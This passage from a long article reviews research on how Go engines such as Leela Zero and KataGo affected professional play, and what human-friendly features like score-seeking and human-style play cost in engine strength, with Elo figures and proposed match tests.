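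Before that date, players' moves lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of winrate compared with Leela Zero's choice. The average loss then fell by 0.76 points, or about 31%. Moves that lowered the winrate by at least 10 points became about a third less common, and the largest mistake in a game shrank by about 22%. Players also chose Leela Zero's preferred move more often, although tournament rules didn't allow them to consult an engine during play.

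Players younger than about 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Choi and colleagues expected younger players to use engines more, but had no records of which players used them. Older players also had access to engines, so the comparison probably understates their effect.

Both studies measure quality with an engine, so a player who merely copied an engine's style would seem to improve. The results of games between people provide an independent check. Younger players' share of wins against older players rose from 53.1% in 2015–16 to 58.5% in 2017–19. After allowing for other differences, Choi and colleagues estimated a gain of 2.4 percentage points, which suggests that the younger players' better moves also helped them win games.

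They found no similar improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, which was much weaker than the top professionals, so extra practice against a computer doesn't seem to explain the later gains. Practice may matter more for weaker players. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) found that early chess computers helped players by standing in for scarce human training partners. According to Choi and colleagues, only players weaker than the computers benefited. An amateur could get that kind of help from an engine well below superhuman strength, including one that plays like a person.

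### Bare moves or analysis tools?

Players could study the moves in AlphaGo's games against professionals and in the 50 self-play games DeepMind published, but they couldn't find out what it would have played after a different reply. Leela Zero, released in October 2017, made this possible. With a display program such as Lizzie, a player could see several candidate moves, each with its winrate and expected continuation. A player who disagreed could try another move and see how the engine would respond.

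Shin, Kim and Kim argued in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) that professionals learned from these tools and hardly at all from AlphaGo's moves alone. They used Leela Zero to judge 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The gap between the players and the engine barely changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but it fell markedly after October 2017, mostly in the first 50 moves. They also presented their findings in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

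South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Players in the military could enter at most about one match a month and had little time or computing power for studying with engines. The table shows how much more the other players improved than those in the military, measured from before AlphaGo's match with Lee:

| Period | Extra improvement, in percentage points | Standard error |
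|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Only the later difference is clearly above zero. Shin and colleagues also checked players who had served in 2015, before strong engines existed, and found that military service had no clear effect on the quality of their moves.

The evidence that the two periods differ is weaker. The estimates are 0.20 points apart, and if they were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.16. Chance could easily produce such a gap. The trend among all the players is stronger evidence for the timing argument, but it has no comparison group.

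That trend has other possible explanations. Professionals may have needed a year or two to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, in which case some of the later improvement would have happened without the tools. Players also had only a few dozen AlphaGo games to study, but they could use Leela Zero to analyze any position, including every mistake from the previous day's match. This analysis might have helped them a great deal even if the engine had shown only its preferred move.

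The studies also give different dates for the start of the change. Choi and colleagues date it to Leela's release in February 2017, eight months before Leela Zero's. They estimate that the improvement was about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release and grew to about 1.3. This gradual rise could mean that players were learning to use the tools, or that they were learning slowly from AlphaGo. The 2023 study by Shin and colleagues treats the events of 2016 and 2017 as a single change, so it can't separate the effect of AlphaGo's games from that of the tools.

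The data can therefore show that most of the improvement came after players gained access to the tools, but not that seeing evaluations and variations caused it. A better test would compare players whose engine shows only its best move with players whose copy of the same engine also shows winrates and variations.

The researchers disagree about whether the tools explained anything. Shin, Kim and Kim describe the winrates and continuations as the engine's "reasoning processes." Choi and colleagues write in *The dual edges of AI* that "AI does not explain." Both descriptions are partly right. A continuation can show that a move fails because the opponent captures five stones, and a strong player may need nothing more. But if the continuation ends in a quiet position with a 3% lower winrate, the player has to work out the reason alone.

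### Did engines teach professionals to play more complicated games?

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied how professional style had changed, using a measure they call strategic tension. Tension is high when the fate of one part of the board depends on several other parts.

To calculate the tension, the researchers placed a stone on a random empty point, recorded how KataGo's ownership map changed, and repeated this several times. They linked groups of stones that tended to change together, and gave stronger links to nearby groups with few empty neighbouring points. They also linked groups to contested areas of the board. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, a number that grows as more parts of the board become connected. For four groups where every link has a strength of 1, the tension is 1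 if the groups form two separate pairs and 3 if every group is linked to every other.

Cerioli and colleagues applied this measure to about 150 professional games from each four-year period between 1980 and 2026. Tension stayed fairly level until around 2008, then rose to a peak in 2016–19 and settled at a higher level than before the rise. Modern professionals also came closer to engines on a chart of two simpler measures, the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones, mostly because captures increased.

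The rise probably doesn't reflect general improvement, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. Beginners had the highest tension, since they fight at close range and leave many weak groups. Professionals seem to have moved towards a different kind of complication, with several unsettled areas spread across the board.

The data do not fully support the claim in the paper's title. The rise in tension began about eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that it coincided with early Monte Carlo programs such as Crazy Stone, but Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professional openings after Crazy Stone's 2015 release. Changes in tournament play or in which professionals were winning could also have raised the tension before 2016. The later peak is consistent with players learning from engines, but the study has no record of who trained with one.

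It also measures which positions players enter, not how well they understand them. In balanced positions, human error rates rose steadily through the late middlegame, while engine error rates stayed low. Professionals may have learned from engines to leave more fights unresolved without becoming equally good at resolving them.

### Copying a move and understanding it

The clearest gains are in the opening, where positions recur and players can prepare at home. In the Korean games, Shin, Kim and Kim saw no obvious improvement between moves 51 and 140. In Choi and colleagues' data, the extra improvement among younger players falls from 0.20 points over the first 30 moves to 0.05 over the first 180. If players had absorbed general principles from engines, they should have improved somewhat in the middlegame too. They may have, but middlegame positions are harder and more varied, so a modest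 gain would be hard to detect.

Opening choices also became more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, the four most common corner sequences made up 8% to 13% of all corner sequences before 2017 and as much as 37% afterwards. By 2021, the ten most common accounted for 66.8% of the sequences started by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those started by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think the strongest players adopted these sequences more because they could work out why the moves were good and how to continue.

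Their other study found that weaker professionals improved slightly more. Both results can be true, because weaker players make more mistakes and can correct some without adopting the newest openings. But neither result shows how well the players understood the moves, since someone who has memorised eight moves in a corner may still not know how to answer an unexpected ninth.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from professionals, who need the least explanation. Shin Jin-seo has said that since 2017 his new way of learning has been to study an engine's suggested moves and their winrates. He can supply the missing reasons because he has studied the game for thousands of hours. A 10-kyu player looking at the same display may see that one move is blue and another is green without understanding why.

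Some of the engines in these studies had also been adapted to suit people. Most of the improvement measured by Choi and colleagues came while Leela Zero was one of the main tools, but data from 2019 onwards include players who trained with KataGo. The records don't show which engine a player used, or how much of the benefit came from stronger moves rather than a clearer display.

None of these studies compares learners taught by a human-like engine with learners taught by an unmodified one. Such a comparison would need amateurs of similar rank, equal study time and a test in positions that neither group had seen. It should also give both groups the same explanations. Otherwise, if the group with the human-like engine improved more, the cause could be better explanations rather than moves that are easier to learn from.

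## What human-friendly play costs in strength

Developers can make an engine easier for people to follow and use by changing how its network is trained, what its search optimizes, or how it chooses its final move. Some of these changes weaken the engine and others strengthen it, so no single figure can describe the effect on strength.

In training, an extra output such as the ownership map can make a network stronger because each game then provides more information, but it can also make the network weaker if it takes up capacity needed for finding good moves. In the search, a weight on points sometimes favours a move with a lower estimated winrate. This can lose games, but because the estimates are imperfect, the larger lead can also save some. At the final choice, a rule that breaks ties doesn't weaken play if the moves really are equal, but a rule that deliberately picks a weaker move weakens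 play by however much worse that move is.

Developers usually measure strength in Elo, a rating scale on which only differences matter. A player rated 10 points above an opponent should win about 51.4% of their games, and one rated 100 points above should win about 64%.

### Effects on training

Wu measured several effects on training through ablation, which means removing one component, training again and comparing the results. In the later version of his paper, Wu ran each test for about two days and had networks from all the runs play about 147,000 games on the full board. These are some of the ratings after equal amounts of self-play:

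| What Wu removed | Elo | Self-play needed to reach that rating, compared with the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1329 | 1.00 times |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 times |
| Global pooling, which passes information across the whole board | 1153 | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and ending rules | 1168 | 1.55 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 times |

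The ownership and score targets made the largest difference in this table. A network trained without them would win about one game in four against the full version. These targets made the engine stronger and also gave users the ownership map and the predicted score.

The drop of 190 points probably includes the effect of the score utility, because the search can't reward points if the network doesn't predict the score. Wu notes in the March 2019 draft that removing these outputs also removed score-seeking. The draft's separate run without score-seeking, described earlier, also learned more slowly, but Wu shows the gap only as learning curves and gives no Elo figure. The draft's Elo ratings came from about 76,000 games between networks from all its runs, at 800 visits per move.

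That run is the best evidence that valuing points can help an engine learn to win. But it covers only early training, up to about expert amateur level, and it mainly tests the games the network learned from. It doesn't show whether a finished network wins more or fewer games when its search values points.

In the KataGo run rated 1168, Wu removed two rules behind the program's polite endings: a tiny preference for passing when playing on wouldn't change the score, and a ban on some pointless moves after repeated passes. He also removed inputs that indicated how close groups were to capture, which areas were completely safe, and whether a ladder, a long chase across the board, would succeed. Wu calls the ending rules minor, so the inputs probably account for nearly all of the 161-point drop. Because he removed the rules and inputs together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the passing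 preference.

Short runs may also fail to show losses in strength that appear later. In the draft, Wu warned that the extra targets might use a small part of the network's capacity, and said that reducing their weight late in training might make the network stronger. He didn't test this. He did find that another widely used feature, support for smaller boards, reduced strength later in training. A run that trained only on the 19×19 board learned slightly more slowly at first but became slightly stronger on that board, and the gap grew over time.

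However, KataGo now uses its score predictions in ways that Wu hadn't developed in 2019. Since version 1.9.0, the search has given less weight to positions where the network predicts that its own estimates of value and score will be wrong. A second policy, added later, is trained mostly on positions where the result or score soon turned out better than expected. According to KataGo's notes on its methods, the change to the weighting, together with another search adjustment, added about 75 Elo, and the second policy added 40 to 90. The notes don't give a separate figure for the score predictions, but removing those predictions today could weaken the search as well as the training.

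The KataGo training run that ended in June 2020 added Japanese rules, stronger handicap play and more accurate score estimates. It finished more than 700 Elo above the 2019 run, according to KataGo's README. Better training methods and a much longer run explain most of that gain, and any strength lost to the new features was small by comparison.

### Training for points alone

KataGo gives winning more weight than points. In *Leela Zero Score* (2022), Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues tested replacing winning with points altogether. The group included the developers of SAI, who had earlier argued that score was unlikely to work as a reward.

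The researchers modified Leela Zero to predict the final score on a 9×9 board and to choose moves by expected score. A new network still had to win at least 55% of 400 games against the current best network to replace it. They stopped training after 1.4 million self-play games, when 40 training cycles in a row had produced no better network.

The final network played sensibly but stopped improving early. It won 92.5% of its games against a SAI network rated about 2500, 48.0% against one rated about 3000, and 15.5% against one rated about 3500. It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the co-authors, despite having a clear advantage in several. Its only win was among the five games it played with 20,000 visits per move instead of 400.

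Pasqualini and colleagues noticed that in balanced positions the program often attacked to increase its margin when it could have won narrowly, and lost the game as a result. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result. This is what one would expect if a large possible gain can outweigh a likely loss.

The experiment was a single run on a small board, and a larger experiment might have produced a stronger player. It also provides little evidence of how much KataGo's score utility reduces its strength, because that utility leaves winning as the main goal.

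### KataGo against perfect endgame play

Most tests of strength compare one imperfect engine with another, but in some endgames a program can calculate the correct result. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) used such a program to test KataGo, and *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) is a shorter account.

Husna and Müller started with 22 endgame puzzles by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each puzzle, White moves first and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly. The exact solver divides the board into areas that don't affect one another, works out every line of play in each area, and combines the results. They also used the solver to play perfect games from some of the puzzles, which gave them 126 more positions. Simplified versions of the hardest puzzle provided another 371.

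KataGo then played out won positions against the solver. It won 109 of 120 games (90.8%) from the first group and all 333 from the second. KataGo used 100 visits per move according to the thesis, but 500 according to the paper.

When KataGo had to find only one move, with 100 visits, it chose a correct move in 98.3% of the positions in the first group. It won fewer complete games because a single mistake can lose a half-point lead. On the 22 original puzzles, which usually have only one or two winning moves, it chose correctly 73.6% of the time.

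Husna and Müller found that KataGo often chose a simple capture over a move worth slightly more. Its mistakes often involved long corridors, narrow strips of open space where several moves have similar values. More search didn't always help. In one puzzle with a single winning move, nearly all the search beyond 25,600 visits went to a losing move.

Score-seeking probably did not cause most of these losses. White leads by only half a point, so giving up even one point loses the game, and the winning moves are also the ones that keep the most points. If KataGo's estimates had been accurate, both parts of its objective would have favoured the same moves. The errors therefore suggest that KataGo evaluated the position poorly.

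In one case Husna describes, the hardest puzzle, KataGo chose C5 because it had a higher utility than D11, although D11 had a higher winrate. The score terms may have determined the choice, but both moves lose. Husna left the score weights at their defaults throughout, so the study can't show whether KataGo would have won more or fewer games without the score terms.

In another game, KataGo was losing and gave up a point it could have kept, so the solver won by 1.5 points instead of 0.5. The score utility rewarded keeping that point, so giving it up was another misjudgement.

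The solver also identified the move that improved a local position the most. In the second group of positions, KataGo found a correct move whenever one existed, but it found the locally best move only 73.8% of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win. The correct moves it chose instead give the same final score against perfect play, so they weren't slack moves in the usual sense. The choice could still matter against a person, who might find one correct move easier to answer than another.

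The tests used KataGo 1.12.4, and KaTrain now comes with version 1.18.1. Newer networks may handle the corridors better.

### What the score weights cost in the search

A direct test would match two copies of the same network that differ only in how heavily their searches weight points. KataGo's notes give Elo figures for several other search changes but none for the score weights.

SAI's results on the 9×9 board are the closest available evidence of how much human-friendly play reduces strength. Averaged over both colours, SAI won 49.6% of games against an equal opponent when it played only to win. When it also sought points, whatever its winrate (λ = 1, μ = 0), it won 34.4%, a loss of about 110 Elo. When it sought points only above a 70% winrate, it won 48.2%, a loss of about 10 Elo that could be due to chance.

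KataGo behaves more like the version with the threshold, so human-friendly play probably reduces its strength in even games by closer to 10 Elo than 110. This is a rough guess, because KataGo uses a different method and people mostly play on a larger board. The effect could even be a small gain.

Another 9×9 result shows that moves a perfect player would avoid can win more games. In May 2020 KataGo led the rankings on CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other. According to the README, it won close to half of its games against the strongest opponents, lost one and drew the rest. A more aggressive version, which sometimes deliberately overplayed, won more than half of its games against the same opponents. It seemed to draw less often and lost a few more games, so which version was better depends on how much a draw is worth.

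Score-seeking has more room to improve play in handicap games. The Jane Street post credits it for KataGo's handicap play but doesn't include a match that isolates its effect.

### Small costs at the final move

The preference for passing should barely reduce KataGo's strength. In the 2019 draft, Wu made the preference smaller than any possible score change, so it could only break ties between moves the search rated equal. The current half-point ending bonus can do harm only if KataGo wrongly evaluates a useful move as gaining nothing.

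The default penalty for repeating a corner pattern is similarly limited, at less than 2 Elo per matching move in an even position.

Reducing the search to save time could cause a larger loss of strength. Wu (writing as lightvector, 2020) estimated in *A new run of KataGo released* that doubling an engine's speed easily adds more than 100 Elo. KataGo's example settings cut the search to 40% when the engine is far ahead, which could lower its strength by over 100 Elo if applied throughout the game. But the cut applies only when a slightly worse move is unlikely to change the winner, so the loss should be far smaller.

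### Giving up strength on purpose

An engine that imitates a 5-kyu player is meant to play weaker, so it is more useful to measure how much strength an engine loses when it imitates strong players. In that case, the user may want a human style without a weaker opponent.

The win rates that Chen and colleagues reported indirectly suggest that the human-like search at its 9-dan setting was about 250 Elo weaker than the plain search. That was a large loss of strength for a gain of about one percentage point in move-matching accuracy, though users could also set the human-like search to play at lower levels.

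KataGo's strong human-style configuration may lose less strength, because the main network still checks its moves, but the release notes don't report a match against ordinary KataGo. Even a drop of several hundred Elo would make no practical difference to most amateurs, who would lose to either version.

### Match tests that would settle the rest

The largest gap in the evidence is how the score weights affect strength in even games. To measure this, a tester could have KataGo play itself with the same network and number of visits on both sides, setting the score weights to zero on one side and leaving them at their defaults on the other. Each side should play each opening once as Black and once as White, and the tester should turn off the reductions in search.

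Such a match needs many games. When Wu played 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, the uncertainty in each result was about 36 Elo. Detecting a 10 Elo difference at two standard errors would take nearly 5,000 games, and detecting 5 Elo about 19,000. Measuring the small effects of the ending bonus and the pattern penalty would take matches at least that long, with each setting changed separately.

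That match would still not measure the effect on training, because the zero-weight side would use a network trained on games in which points counted. A fuller experiment would train two networks that differed only in score-seeking, continue well past the level of the 2019 tests, and let each play with the score weights on and off. Comparing the four combinations would separate the effect of score-seeking on the network from its effect on the search.

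Handicap play needs a different test, in which KataGo plays a weaker opponent, such as a Human SL profile, and researchers measure how many stones it can give at each setting while still winning half its games. For the endgame, researchers could repeat Husna's experiment with the score weights switched off and add positions in which White leads by 5 or 10 points. White could give up points in those positions and still win, so researchers could use the solver to measure how often score-seeking saves points and how often it loses the game.
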